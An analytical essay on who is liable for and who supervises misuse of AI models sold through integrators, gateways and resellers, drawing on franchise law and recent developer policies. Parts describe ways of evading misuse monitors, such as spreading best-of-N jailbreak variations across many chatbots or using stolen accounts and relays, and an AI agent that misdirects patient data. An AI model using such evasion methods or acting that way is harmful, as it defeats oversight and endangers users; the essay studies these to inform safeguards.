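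A pharmacy chatbot with a small "powered by" label raises the same question. A patient may trust the chatbot more because they recognise the developer's name. But the developer could argue that the label identifies a supplier of technology, much as the sign identified the building. That argument would be weaker if the developer had advertised its model as something to rely on for medical advice wherever people found it.

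### Why franchisors can't just stop supervising

A franchisor that gives up its inspections and manuals to avoid vicarious liability may lose its US trademark rights. Customers rely on a trademark to know what quality to expect, so a company that licenses its mark must take reasonable steps to control the quality of what others sell under it. If it does not, a court can treat the mark as abandoned.

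Control is also part of what makes a business a franchise. *Vicarious Liability*, an article on the Wiley law firm's website, says the Federal Trade Commission's definition requires the franchisor to have significant control over the franchisee's methods or give significant help with them. Franchisors therefore try to control quality without running the franchisee's business. *Franchisors in a Jam* (Emerson, 2022) says they "tread lightly" when setting up oversight. After the Pennsylvania ruling, the law firm Duane Morris warned that franchisors there might have to choose between limiting their legal risk and keeping quality consistent.

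Courts disagree about how trademark law should affect liability. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned that standards and inspections that protect a trademark should not, by themselves, make a franchisor liable for its franchisee's conduct. Warren acknowledged that McDonald's might need some of its rules to keep its trademark, but sent the case to a jury anyway.

### Does liability discourage oversight?

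Applied to AI, the franchisors' dilemma becomes an argument against making developers liable for what integrators do:

1. A developer that controls how an integrator works is more likely to be liable for the integrator's wrongdoing.
2. The developer can avoid that control, for instance by not monitoring requests or inspecting products.
3. It will do so if the expected liability costs more than the control is worth to it.
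4. Liability based on control therefore discourages developers from overseeing integrators.

The first premise is true only of some kinds of control. In Wisconsin, a developer could publish a usage policy, inspect the chatbot company's safety tests and close its account for a breach without having enough control to make it liable for the company's conduct. An agent must also act on somebody else's behalf. Domino's did not dispute that this condition was met in the Oregon accident case, but a developer probably would, because a chatbot company buys access to a model to sell its own product to its own customers. A reseller that sells the developer's service under the developer's name looks more like an agent.

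Monitoring may be riskier because it gives the developer knowledge of dangerous use. The claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies depended on what Google actually knew. A developer that reads a series of dangerous conversations and does nothing makes such a claim easier to prove.

The second premise is weaker than it seems, because in Oregon and Pennsylvania a right to control counts even if the company never uses it. A developer whose contract lets it supervise the chatbot's daily operation would gain little protection from choosing not to, and would have to give up the right instead. Liability is therefore most likely to do harm through its effect on how contracts are worded.

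Domino's provides some evidence of this. A Florida appeals court ruled against the company in 1993 and called its manual "a veritable bible" for running a store. Domino's still had 50 pages of standards in 2016, so the threat of liability had not made it give up detailed control. But its contract with Poff removed any right or duty to instruct his staff about safety and security, even though Domino's supplied training programs on those subjects. The dissenting judges in *Patterson* objected to giving so much weight to contract terms meant to shield the franchisor. An AI developer might similarly keep the powers that protect its business while disclaiming those that protect patients.

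### Liability for careless help

A developer that volunteers to make an integrator's product safer can also be liable for its own carelessness. Section 324A of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers companies that undertake a service for someone else and should recognise that it is necessary to protect third parties. If the company performs the service carelessly and somebody suffers physical harm, it can be liable in any of these situations:

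- its carelessness increased the risk
- it had taken over a duty that the other company owed to the injured person
- the other company or the injured person relied on the service, and the harm resulted from that reliance

Suppose the developer offers to screen the chatbot's answers for dangerous doses. The chatbot company then removes its own filter, and the developer carelessly leaves its screening switched off for a week. A patient injured that week would have a good argument under this rule. The argument would be much weaker if the developer had promised only to screen for requests about weapons, because nobody could reasonably have relied on it to check doses.

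This rule does favour a company that never offers to help. In *Massage Heights v. Hagman*, a massage therapist with a criminal record sexually assaulted a client, Danette Hagman. A jury put 15% of the responsibility on the franchisor. A Texas appeals court agreed that the franchisor had been negligent, because it had not given franchisees a list of crimes that should disqualify applicants. The Texas Supreme Court reversed that ruling, according to its *Case Summaries* (2025). The franchisor did not control hiring, so it owed Hagman no duty of care, and she had too little evidence that it had been careless in anything it had undertaken to do.

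The franchisor won partly because it had stayed out of hiring. But a developer can do some safety work without guaranteeing that every product is safe. It can specify what it checks, tell integrators to keep their own safeguards, and warn them before it stops checking. Section 324A can make a developer liable if it promises protection and then provides it carelessly, and that liability is worth keeping.

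### Duties and safe harbours

Legislators could change the incentive with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. They could also make monitoring compulsory, and they might need to do both.

Suppose a careless integrator causes expected harm of 100 and cannot pay for it. The developer could spend 5 on monitoring and reduce the expected harm to 40. If it monitors, there is a 20% chance that a court will treat it as in control and make it pay for the remaining harm, so its expected cost is 5 for monitoring plus 8 for liability, or 13. Assume the developer gets no other benefit from monitoring and the expected fine for breaching a duty to monitor is 10.

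| Rule | Developer's cost if it monitors | Developer's cost if it doesn't | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitoring exposes it to liability | 13 | 0 | Don't monitor |
| Same 20% chance of liability either way | 13 | 20 | Monitor |
| Safe harbour for monitoring | 5 | 0 | Don't monitor |
| Duty to monitor, no safe harbour | 13 | 10 | Don't monitor |
| Duty to monitor and safe harbour | 5 | 10 | Monitor |

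Monitoring costs 5 and prevents 60 of harm, so it is worth doing in every row. The objection to liability is correct for the first row. The second row also includes liability, but the developer monitors there because ignoring the integrator no longer protects it. A safe harbour alone removes the penalty for monitoring but gives the developer no reason to pay for it.

US internet law offers a precedent. In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable as the publisher of a user's post, partly because it screened what users wrote. Congress responded the next year with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites that remove objectionable material in good faith. Websites could then moderate without becoming liable as publishers, but the law did not require them to.

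A safe harbour for AI developers should be narrower. It could stop courts from treating monitoring as proof of control, while leaving a developer liable if it found a serious danger and ignored it. Even without a safe harbour, a duty to monitor would help a developer in court, because the developer could argue that it was only doing what the law required. Franchisors make the same argument about trademark law.

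### Where developers differ from franchisors

Domino's inspected the Pennsylvania store three to five times a year, for about an hour each time, and had no way of stopping a driver from making a bad turn. A developer that runs its own model, by contrast, processes every request and can refuse one before the user sees an answer. That weakens the Wisconsin court's argument that liability would do little for safety. The court's test could even count against the developer. If a model's answer harms a patient, the company running the model arguably controls the daily operation of the thing that caused the harm.

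This point is stronger in case A than in case B, where the developer would have had no reason to block the wrong dose. In the pharmacy example, the argument applies to the reseller, which runs the servers. The developer of an open-weight model that runs on somebody else's machines has less daily control than any franchisor.

Developers also know their customers less well than franchisors know their franchisees. Domino's had about 9,000 stores worldwide at the time of *Patterson*, and most of its franchisees had managed one of its stores for at least a year before getting their own. A large developer can have many thousands of business customers and may never have spoken to most of them. Software can check all their requests for obvious abuse, but it can't replace an inspector who knows what a particular business does. Having many customers is therefore a better excuse for missing a mistake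 in one pharmacy's chatbot than for having no filter.

Finally, the developer's name often doesn't appear on the product. A patient who sees only the pharmacy's name can hardly claim to have relied on the developer, so apparent agency is more useful against the pharmacy chain. Trademark law also gives the developer no reason to check the quality of a chatbot that doesn't carry its mark. Franchisors kept inspecting despite the lawsuits partly because the outlets carried their names, an incentive that a developer can avoid by leaving its name off the product.

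## How developers approve and supervise resellers

A model developer may not know that a company is reselling its model, because a reseller can open an ordinary business account and pass other people's requests through it. Developers try to keep control by requiring permission for resale and by writing rules that each buyer should pass on to the next. OpenAI and Anthropic updated their rules in November 2026.

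### The sales channels and their contracts

A customer can have a direct contract with one model developer and only a public licence from another, even when it buys both models through the same cloud platform. Under AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the legal seller of Claude, and customers accept Anthropic's terms, although Amazon runs the model and takes the payment. Amazon is the seller of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and customers accept the licence that comes with each model.

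A reseller may handle little more than the sale. When a US government agency orders Claude from the technology reseller Carahsoft, for example, Anthropic's terms govern how the agency uses the model.

A gateway usually has one contract with its customer and others with its suppliers. The best-known gateway, OpenRouter, offers more than 300 models at the developers' own prices and charges a 5.5% fee when customers add credit, according to *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. In August the payments company Stripe announced it was buying OpenRouter, reportedly for about $7.5 billion.

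| Channel | Example | Who takes the order or payment | Whose terms the customer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform, with the developer as seller | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Anthropic's and Amazon's |
| Cloud platform as seller | Qwen on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's, plus the model's licence |
| Agent | Carahsoft | Carahsoft | Anthropic's for use of the model |
| Gateway | OpenRouter | The gateway | The gateway's, with any developer's rules it passes on |
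| Unauthorised reseller | Sellers on online marketplaces | The reseller | None that the developer has approved |

### How Anthropic's rules reach a pharmacy

A flow-down clause obliges a buyer to impose the seller's rules on its own customers. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot runs on Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The chatbot company has then accepted Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, which AWS publishes in a version from August 2025. These clauses matter most here:

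- **A.1** lets the company build Claude into products for its own customers and end users, whom the terms call "Users".
- **D.2** allows the company and its users to use Claude only in line with Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported countries. The company must also answer reasonable requests for information about who it is and how it uses the model.
- **D.4** forbids resale unless Anthropic expressly approves it.
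- **D.5** makes the company responsible for everything that happens under its account.
- **I.3** lets Anthropic suspend the company's access if the company or any of its users breaks the rules.
- **K.2** makes the company defend Anthropic, and pay any judgment, if a third party sues over users' inputs or over use that broke the policy. Anthropic loses this protection to the extent that its own misconduct or breach gave rise to the claim.

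The indemnity in K.2 has no cap, but the terms cap most other liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

These clauses make the chatbot company answerable for what its users do, which gives it a strong reason to pass Anthropic's rules on to the pharmacy chain, but none requires it to write them into their contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) come closer to a strict flow-down clause. API customers must "ensure" that their end users follow OpenAI's documentation, and customers who use one voice feature must "require" end users to tell people that AI generated the speech.

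Passing on the rules could have prevented the wrong dose in case B. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a qualified person must review any advice about an individual's medication, including the dose, before it reaches that individual. General explanations of how a treatment works are exempt. The chatbot could therefore repeat what a leaflet says about doses, but a pharmacist would have to check its answer before it told a parent how much to give a particular six-year-old.

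The pharmacists work for the pharmacy chain, which has no contract with Anthropic. They will learn about the rule only if the chatbot company tells the chain. The company may be reluctant to, because a chatbot that needs a pharmacist to check its advice is harder to sell. If the company leaves out the pharmacist's check and the patient sues Anthropic, K.2 puts the cost on the chatbot company, as far as it can pay.

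### Where flow-down breaks

Anthropic applies its usage policy to everyone who submits inputs, including cloud and reseller customers and the end users of products that contain Claude. A patient using such a product, for example, has no contract with Anthropic and may not know that Anthropic is involved, because the policy requires products to disclose that they use AI but not which company's AI they use. In practice, Anthropic can enforce its policy against such a person only by blocking requests or acting against the company whose account the requests came through.

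A developer's terms can also conflict with a reseller's. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers on a cloud platform must follow both the platform's policies and Anthropic's, and Anthropic takes no responsibility for the platform. The same terms let Anthropic review prompts to designated models, even on cloud platforms. But according to Amazon's documentation in late November, Amazon did the reviewing and shared nothing. A customer who read both documents would struggle to tell which company was monitoring for misuse.

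Compliance is harder for a gateway because it sells models from developers with different rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban real-money gambling, which Anthropic's policy does not mention. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content in general, while OpenAI bans narrower categories such as sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content. A gateway that automatically picks a model for each request must either apply the stricter rule to everyone or check each request against the rules for the model it picks.

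Even when rules are consistent, someone has to check that companies follow them. Clause D.2 lets Anthropic ask questions, but it gives no right to inspect the chatbot or the company's records. The company has a reason to hide problems, because it could lose its access if it reports them. A developer could ask for the inspection rights that franchisors have, though auditing thousands of customers would be expensive.

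These problems grow with each extra company. If a gateway, a chatbot company and a pharmacy chain each had a 90% chance of passing a rule on correctly, the rule would reach the end user intact only 73% of the time.

### OpenAI's approval rule

Since 20 November 2026, anyone running a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that lets third parties use OpenAI's models directly, has needed OpenAI's prior review and approval. An application does not need approval merely because it uses the models to power its own features. The pharmacy chatbot therefore does not need approval, but a gateway that sold the chatbot company its access would. The chatbot must still follow the rest of the policy. For example, it cannot give tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

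OpenAI once reviewed ordinary applications too. According to the policy's changelog, in October 2022 OpenAI stopped making their creators wait for approval. The next month it stopped requiring them to register and relied on monitoring instead. OpenAI now requires approval again, but for a much smaller group of companies.

OpenAI does not explain the exemption in the policy, but there are good reasons for it. A pharmacy chatbot adds its own instructions and filters and has a recognisable purpose against which OpenAI can judge unusual requests, whereas a gateway's customers may be doing almost anything. Reviewing gateways is also practical because there are far fewer of them than applications.

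The boundary is still unclear because the policy does not define direct access, and a general chatbot that forwards whatever people type gives them nearly as much freedom as a gateway does. The rule is clearer for cloud platforms. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), express permissions in existing agreements continue to apply, so a platform with a contract to sell OpenAI's models probably does not need separate approval. A gateway that buys from that platform probably needs its own approval, even if it has never dealt with OpenAI.

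Services still have duties after they are approved. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported that approved services must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate and address suspected misuse, and align enforcement across their services.

The duty to maintain safeguards makes sense because only some safeguards are built into the model. According to Huxiu, OpenAI distinguished in its announcement between safeguards inside the model and those in the systems and people around it. A reseller whose gateway forwards requests to OpenAI's servers can't remove the model's trained refusals, but it can sell to anonymous customers and ignore complaints about them.

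The duty to examine misuse addresses the problem of shared accounts. If the dangerous questions in case A arrive through a gateway, OpenAI may see only the gateway's account, unless the gateway sends an identifier that distinguishes its users. But the gateway can trace the questions to the chatbot company and ask it to find the person responsible.

Coordinated enforcement is meant to stop customers banned by one gateway from moving to another. Huxiu takes it to mean that a ban on one site will apply on all of them. EconoTimes describes it more loosely, in terms that could also mean services must treat similar conduct in similar ways. A shared ban would be more effective against determined abusers, but a customer banned by mistake on one gateway would also be banned on the rest.

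The policy sets no criteria or deadline for approval and does not provide for inspecting a gateway afterwards. OpenAI may cover these in private contracts. If it does not, approval shows only that a gateway made acceptable promises at the start, which is weak evidence of how it treats suspicious customers a year later.

### Anthropic's policy of 12 November

Anthropic's update took effect eight days before OpenAI's and focuses on who may use Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that the policy bars use in unsupported regions. It also bars organisations that are headquartered or legally registered in such a region, or whose majority owners or controllers are there. Anthropic called this a clarification of its existing policy.

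Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict resale. Anthropic's Bedrock terms already required express approval, and its usage policy bans reselling Claude "through unauthorized means". The main difference is that OpenAI has announced what approved services must do to supervise their customers. Anthropic's usage policy and Bedrock terms set no comparable duties for authorised resellers, though its private contracts might.

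Anthropic's customers may not give access to anyone in breach of its regional policy, so a reseller needs to know who owns the companies it sells to. They also may not help a person or organisation that Anthropic has banned get around the ban by giving them access. A reseller can reliably follow the second rule only if Anthropic tells it who is banned, and the policy contains no promise that Anthropic will do so.

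### Safety measure or barrier to competition?

The case for requiring resellers to be approved is strongest when the developer cannot see their customers. A reseller can identify an abusive account more easily than the developer can, but it earns money from that account and may bear little of the harm. The developer can correct that incentive by making the reseller's access to the model depend on supervising its customers, as in the earlier worked example.

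b.ai, a gateway founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, shows what is at stake. It had more than two million users by early July and offers blockchain logins and anonymous payment. Huxiu argues that it will have to change substantially or give up OpenAI's models, because it cannot investigate customers whom it cannot identify. That seems right, at least for serious misuse. A gateway could block an anonymous account, but it would have trouble recognising the same person when they opened another.

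Huxiu also argues that OpenAI is protecting its revenue. Some resellers undercut its prices with credit from pooled accounts, and approval gives OpenAI influence over the other resellers' customer information and risk controls. Approved gateways also do some of OpenAI's policing. Large ones such as OpenRouter can afford to comply and may welcome a rule that keeps out smaller competitors. Parts of this account are speculation about motives, as Huxiu partly admits, but the incentives exist. Gateways also make it easy to switch to another developer's model, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to want control over them even if they are safe.

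The wording of the rules gives the critics some support. Anthropic's clause D.4 forbids unapproved resale and building a competing product in the same sentence. OpenAI's November update also clarified its ban on using its models' outputs to train substitutes. OpenAI says it bans this because such training can copy a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That concern is reasonable, but the ban also covers substitutes that are as safe as the original.

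A rule can serve both purposes, so the developer's motive matters less than how it uses its power. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing its criteria, giving reasons when it refuses a gateway, and disregarding the gateway's prices and sales of rival models when it decides. The fraud behind some cheap resale is a good reason to act against stolen accounts, but it doesn't justify turning away an honest gateway that pays full price.

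### The unauthorised market

Approval has little effect on resellers that never ask for it. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to American models, including Claude and ChatGPT. The developers ban the use of these models in China, but such resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. The article, in the US legal publication Lawfare, argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue these resellers.

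*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), published on the blog of the security company Vectoral, divides the trade into merchants who supply accounts, operators who pool them, and "relays" that sell access to the public. Some of the pooled accounts belong to consumer applications rather than to the developers' own services. An application exempt from OpenAI's approval rule can therefore become a source of unauthorised resale without its owner's consent.

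The ten cheapest relays that Lenhard tracks charge 94% to 98% less than the official price. Discounts that large suggest that the accounts are illegitimate or that customers are getting a different model. But subsidies can explain some low prices. Sun said b.ai was spending at least 100,000 yuan a day on them.

Researchers tested what buyers receive in *Real Money, Fake Models*, an audit that the security conference ACM CCS accepted for 2026. They compared developers' official APIs with unofficial "shadow" APIs that claimed to offer the same models. As Huxiu summarised the results, the researchers looked at three things:

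- **Usefulness:** performance differed from the official service by up to 47.21%.
- **Safety:** the shadow services behaved unpredictably.
- **Identity:** 45.83% of fingerprint tests, which check whether answers match the patterns of the advertised model, failed.

The performance figure is the largest gap, so a typical buyer may lose much less. The identity figure of 45.83% is a share of tests, not the share of resellers that cheated. Huxiu blames the poor performance mainly on resellers that ration computing time and add extra processing. These practices could make a genuine model perform worse, but they explain the failed identity tests less convincingly. If resellers substituted another model, that would explain both results more simply.

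Some resellers also attack their customers. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, another study that Huxiu describes, researchers bought access to 28 paid services and collected 400 free ones. Nine of the services inserted malicious code, 17 tried to steal Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency.

Now suppose the chatbot company unknowingly buys from a relay that advertises Claude. Misuse monitoring fails because the relay has little reason to investigate a paying customer, and Anthropic sees accounts in other people's names, if it receives the requests at all. The chatbot company's own safety tests may also be worthless, because the relay can switch models after testing.

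If a patient then receives a wrong dose, the chatbot company may report the incident to Anthropic even though another developer's model gave the answer. The relay could correct the mistake only by admitting what it had done. If Anthropic withdrew a dangerous model or issued a warning about it, the chatbot company would not be on its list of customers to notify. Closing the relay's accounts would stop some of the traffic, but could also cut off the pharmacies without notice.

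A public list of approved resellers would help honest buyers avoid this situation, but it would not stop buyers who choose a relay because they want cheap or forbidden access.

### Domain names and cloud accounts

Other online industries have made the upstream company responsible for its resellers. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names, accredits the registrars that sell them. Many registrars sell through resellers. Under section 3.12 of ICANN's 2013 accreditation agreement, a registrar must have a written contract with each reseller and remains responsible for complying with the agreement even when a reseller does the work. The reseller's contract with the customer must include ICANN's required terms and provide a way to identify the registrar. A registrar that learns a reseller is causing it to breach the agreement must take reasonable steps to enforce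 its contract with that reseller.

This arrangement would close some of the gaps in AI contracts. The pharmacy chain would receive the developer's safety rules in writing and know which company to contact if the chatbot company ignored a complaint. The upstream company could not excuse itself by blaming a reseller. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, however, mostly shift responsibility from the developer to its customer.

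ICANN also does not compete with registrars by selling domain names to the public. OpenAI sells access to its own models while deciding which other companies may do so, which makes its approval decisions harder to trust. An independent body could set the standards for AI resellers, although it would have more to check, because a domain name has one registered holder and leaves a lasting record, while a gateway may handle millions of short requests from customers its operator barely knows.

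In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. A cloud company would have had to act against a reseller that failed to run proper checks. The proposal concerned rented computing power, so it would not have covered every service that sells access to a model. The problem was similar, though, because the cloud company knew the reseller but not the person using its machines.

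The instruction to cover resellers came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The revocation did not itself withdraw the proposal.

Identity checks would make it harder to build the pools of accounts that unauthorised resellers depend on. They would also burden small resellers and people with good reasons for privacy, and a verified customer can still misuse a model. It would be sensible to require stricter checks for companies that want to resell access or buy it in very large amounts than for someone building a single chatbot.

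## Who watches for misuse, and with what information

Somebody has to examine the requests to find out what a customer's users are doing, because checking who the customer is does not reveal it. In case A, the user has worded the requests to look harmless. Each company in the chain holds different evidence about this user, and the companies that can compare the most requests have the least information about who sent them.

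### One question, seen from each company

Suppose the user's fifth question is about how to store a certain chemical. Read without the first four, it sounds like a question about safety rather than a step towards making something dangerous.

The pharmacy chain may know who the user is, if its website requires a login, and whether they have ever collected a prescription. It can close the user's account, but it probably won't read the chat unless the chatbot company flags it.

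The chatbot company sees all five questions and knows what its product is for. Few patients need to store industrial chemicals, so the company can treat a question about storing them as odd, even though it would be normal in a laboratory's chatbot. The company can refuse to answer, end the conversation or lock the user out.

The reseller receives the question from the chatbot company's account. A model doesn't retain earlier requests, so a chatbot's software usually resends the conversation so far, along with the chatbot's standing instructions. From these, the reseller's filter may be able to detect that this is a pharmacy chatbot and that four other questions came first. But if the user starts a new conversation each time, the reseller, like a gateway, receives five separate requests mixed in with those of thousands of patients.

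The developer receives nothing in this arrangement. If it ran the servers itself, it could compare requests from all its customers, which is its main advantage as a monitor. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If an attacker spread 300 variations evenly over ten chatbots that use the same model, each chatbot's integrator would see 30 strange requests and might ignore them. A developer running the servers would see all 300 and could recognise the shared wording, even without knowing who sent them.

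Some attackers also use other people's accounts. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some misuse in 2026 involved credentials stolen from business customers, and such misuse is difficult to detect without monitoring for abnormal traffic. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Checking the account holder's identity would not have helped much if the account holder was a victim.

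### OpenAI's safety identifiers

A safety identifier is a code that shows which requests came from the same end user without giving that person's name. It passes a little of what the integrator knows up to the developer. OpenAI uses these codes for GPT-5 and later models, in roughly this order:

1. The chatbot company gives each user a code that stays the same over time. It can make one by hashing the user's email address, which means putting it through a formula that is hard to reverse.
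2. The company attaches the code to every request.
3. OpenAI's classifiers, which are automated filters, sort requests by risk. OpenAI may delay an answer while it runs more checks, and the user receives nothing if the request fails them.
4. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that code. Later requests with the same code fail.
5. If the company's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If they continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole company's access to the model.

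OpenAI currently uses these blocks for suspicious biological and chemical activity, so they could apply in case A. A code lets OpenAI block one person without suspending the chatbot company's whole account.

The rules differ for models that OpenAI considers especially capable of hacking. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily suspend a customer's whole organisation if the customer sends no codes. If the customer does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The customer can appeal if it needs access back before the seven-day suspension ends, but under the general system for GPT-5, OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual code.

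The chatbot company makes the codes, so it could let a wrongly blocked patient back in by issuing a new one. It could also let a guilty user back in this way, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI asks integrators to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and its *Safety best practices* advises them to make users register and says a credit card or ID check reduces the risk further. For people who are not logged in, an integrator can send a code for the session instead, so a blocked user may only have to start a new session. Letting anyone ask a pharmacy about cough syrup without logging in is convenient for patients, but blocks on the pharmacy's users will be weak.

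Codes also may not link one person's activity across products. The attacker who used ten chatbots would probably have ten codes, unless the integrators hashed the same email address the same way. The developer would still have to match the requests by their content.

Above all, the codes are optional. Integrators have a good reason to send them, since they could otherwise lose their whole account, but one that has never been warned may not bother. An integrator must also send the code separately through each API it uses, so it could identify a chatbot's users when they type but forget to do so when they speak.

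### What OpenAI tells its customers

An integrator can route OpenAI's warnings about a particular code to the staff who investigate abuse. OpenAI also sends alerts about a different danger, an AI agent that misreads its user's instructions. For instance, a pharmacy's agent might send patients' records to the wrong company even though nobody has misused it. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, an automated system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. The customer receives an alert number and uses it to look up the details, which are a broad category, such as "potentially_unintended_data_transfer", and the request and response numbers. The customer then has to find the conversation in its own records.

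The monitor's coverage depends on technical choices that the integrator may have made for other reasons. OpenAI can automatically stop a conversation only if the integrator's software uses one of three features that let OpenAI recognise later requests as part of the same conversation. Otherwise, OpenAI can only send an alert. The monitor does not cover requests made through Chat Completions, an older OpenAI API, although other safety checks still apply.

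The monitor also works after the fact, so the agent may have sent the records before OpenAI notices. An alert does not prove that anything went wrong, and OpenAI warns that the system can miss real problems. The company tells customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for important actions.

### What gateways pass on

A gateway can break the link between a developer and an integrator's users, or it can preserve the link by forwarding a code for each user. Vercel, a software company, runs a gateway that accepts one code per user and converts it to the format each developer expects, according to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*. The gateway forwards codes to OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic models, including those that cloud platforms run. If one model is unavailable and the gateway switches to another, it sends the code to the new model too.

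The user codes that Vercel forwards also leave gaps in monitoring. For embeddings, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning, Vercel forwards a code only to OpenAI's models. The code is useful only to a company that monitors the requests. When Vercel sends a Claude request through Amazon Bedrock, the code may help Amazon find an abusive user, but Anthropic probably learns nothing from it.

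### How Amazon and Anthropic divided the job

On Amazon Bedrock, a developer and a reseller shared a single monitoring duty, then changed how they divided it a few months later. Customers can still use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 without Amazon keeping their prompts or the answers, with an exception for images of child sexual abuse.

When Claude Fable 5 became available on 9 June 2026, AWS customers who wanted to use it had to agree, by choosing the "provider_data_share" setting, that Anthropic could keep their data for 30 days and have people review it. AWS warned in its announcement that the data would leave "AWS's data and security boundary". On 12 June, Anthropic asked Amazon to cut off access to the model, citing a US export control order. Access resumed on 1 July.

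The companies stopped the sharing at some point that summer. In mid-June, AWS still listed it as the only permitted setting for Fable 5. By late July, Anthropic's policy was that content retained on Bedrock stayed with Amazon. Fable 5.1, launched on 1 September, required a new setting, "aws_review", under which Amazon keeps the content and reviews it. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed the requirement in a test the next day. The old setting still exists, but AWS now calls it "legacy" and shares nothing with developers even if a customer has chosen it.

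In November 2026, the standard terms were as follows.

| Model on Bedrock | What Amazon keeps for abuse detection | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss open-weight models | Nothing | Nobody |
| OpenAI's other models | Requests and answers that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All requests and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated systems and, in some cases, Amazon's staff |

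AWS's documentation doesn't make it entirely clear when Amazon's staff may read a conversation with a Fable model. In early November, AWS's page on abuse detection limited human review to traffic that a classifier had flagged. Its page on data retention, from later that month, allows review "on any request". A pharmacy choosing a model would want to know which page is right.

Leaving the review to Amazon has advantages. The content stays with a company the customer already deals with, and Amazon can compare it with billing records and suspend the account.

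But neither company now sees all the traffic. If the attacker with 300 variations sends half through Bedrock and half through Anthropic's own platform, each company sees 150. Anthropic also probably knows the most about attacks on its models, but Amazon doesn't say on its data retention page whether reviewers tell Anthropic what they find, even in summary. A private contract may cover this. If it doesn't, Amazon could discover a new way around Claude's safeguards and Anthropic could go on training models with the same weakness.

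### Keeping the logs with the customer

Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced systems that look for patterns across requests without letting their own staff read them. Anthropic's, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), entered public beta in November. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August and planned to start introducing it in September. At the time of the preview, Anthropic was requiring business customers to accept 30 days' data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

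The table compares the two systems with Bedrock's standard terms for the Fable models, based on OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and Pogorelec's account of EFS.

| | Bedrock's standard terms | EFS on Bedrock | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the content is** | With Amazon | In the customer's own cloud storage | In the customer's storage, or in OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys |
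| **Who runs the automated monitor** | Amazon | Amazon | OpenAI |
| **Who receives alerts** | Amazon | The customer | The customer; OpenAI gets only the type and severity |
| **Whose staff can read the content** | Amazon's | The customer's | The customer's, unless it shares the content |

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when the culprit is a rogue employee or someone using a stolen password, because the customer can investigate and knows what normal work looks like. It makes much less sense when the customer is the culprit, because the alert warns the people responsible for the misuse. OpenAI keeps enough information to cut such a customer off. Anthropic's announcement doesn't cover what happens if a customer ignores an alert under EFS. Under its older agreements not to retain data, Anthropic still kept the classifiers' results to enforce its policy, and it would be sensible to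 do the same under EFS.

It is also unclear how well either system could connect requests from two customers that keep separate logs under separate keys. OpenAI intends its system to address attackers who coordinate across accounts, but The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that OpenAI had published no technical details when it announced the system, so outsiders could not check the claim.

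The systems move some of the cost to customers along with the data. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storage, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warned that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A large bank already has a security team for that. The chatbot company may have nobody to review alerts, and it may not qualify anyway. Until the end of 2026, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock with no retention, but AWS restricts this to internal use, which would probably exclude a chatbot that the company sells to pharmacies.

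### Monitoring and confidentiality

People tell a pharmacy chatbot about pregnancies, infections and drug use. Each additional company that might read those conversations adds legal work and another place they could leak from. InfoQ reported that under the June terms, Anthropic became a "sub-processor", a company that handles personal data on behalf of another processor. Regulated customers would have had to amend contracts, update their lists of sub-processors and reconsider their legal basis for using the data. One commenter with US health data had a contract with Amazon that allowed sharing, but no such contract with Anthropic.

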